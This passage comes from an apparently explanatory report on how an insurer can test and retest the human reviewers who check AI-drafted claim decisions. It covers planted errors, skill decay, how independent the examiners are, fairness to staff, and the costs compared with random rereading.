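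Gan and Gan show why reviewers need to start above the minimum. In their hypothetical example, skill (measured as the square of d′) falls by 10% each period, and people must still meet the minimum in the fourth period, so they have to start with about 1.37 times the minimum. For the insurer, with three-month periods and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a reviewer who must still catch 80% of errors in the last quarter has to start the year catching about 90%.

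A yearly supervised test is therefore a reasonable starting point, since the simulations and planted errors can reveal problems sooner. The insurer should also repeat the test when a new version of the AI makes different mistakes, or when a reviewer returns after six months away. *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education* found that people retained resuscitation skills better after spaced training than after a single session, which favours short refreshers during the year. The insurer can then adjust the interval based on its own results. The team sees about 1,100 planted errors a quarter, enough to detect a fall of three or four percentage points in its detection rate.

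### Who runs the checks, and fairness to staff

In Houston, a quality division that reports directly to senior management prepares most of the test cases and tracks the results. The insurer should likewise keep the examiners separate from the claims department, whose managers want high scores and a short queue. A smaller insurer could hire outside specialists, as Hunter and colleagues suggest for reliance drills. Before anyone takes the test, two experts working independently should reach the same decision on every test draft.

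Reviewers should know in advance that the insurer plants errors in some drafts, how often it does so, and what happens to a reviewer who misses one, but they do not need to know which drafts these are. They should be able to see every case they got wrong and challenge the official answer. If a challenge succeeds, the insurer should correct everyone's score. Reviewers with a disability should get the same adjustments in the test as they do at work.

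Pay should not depend on the difference between 17 and 19 errors caught, because that difference is mostly luck. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends removing output targets that discourage careful review. If an insurer pays reviewers a bonus for clearing the queue but penalises them for missed errors, they have to guess whether speed or accuracy matters more.

### Costs and the case for a simpler check

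Each reviewer spends a day on the supervised test, an hour on the policy questions and another day on two half-day simulations. The invented claims, both faulty and sound, make up one draft in every 100 and take about 2.2 days a year to review. The total is a little over four days a year, or 2% of working time. Across the team, the insurer loses the equivalent of about four fifths of one full-time reviewer's working time.

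Writing the cases could take more time. The forty reviewers see 4,400 planted errors a year. If an expert needed half an hour to prepare each one, the work would take 2,200 hours, more than one person's full-time job. Showing each error to ten reviewers on different days would cut this to 220 hours, but reviewers could then warn one another.

The simplest alternative is for a second person to reread a random sample of each reviewer's real decisions. This needs no invented claims and can reveal errors that nobody thought to plant. But only 2% of drafts are wrong, so the second reader would have to reread about 1,000 to find 20 wrong ones. At the normal pace, that takes ten working days per reviewer, compared with an hour and a half for a reviewer to process 20 planted errors. The second reader would also miss some errors.

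Minor, reversible errors may not justify the full design. *Counting the Bandages* counts an escaped error as ten hours of work and a full check of a draft, with nine lookups, as 27 minutes. On those figures, checking every line saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts are wrong. At the insurer's rate of 2%, a full check would take 27 minutes and save an average of 12. An insurer that settles small claims for lost luggage, and quickly corrects mistakes when customers complain, could reasonably use a yearly test with 20 errors and reread a few decisions each month.

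The calculation is different for an insurer that decides whether to pay for urgent medical treatment, because a patient may not have time to appeal. If this insurer can't afford all three checks, it should drop the simulation rather than the planted errors, since only the planted errors show how often wrong decisions get through on an ordinary day. It would then need another way to rehearse an AI failure, such as an announced annual exercise.
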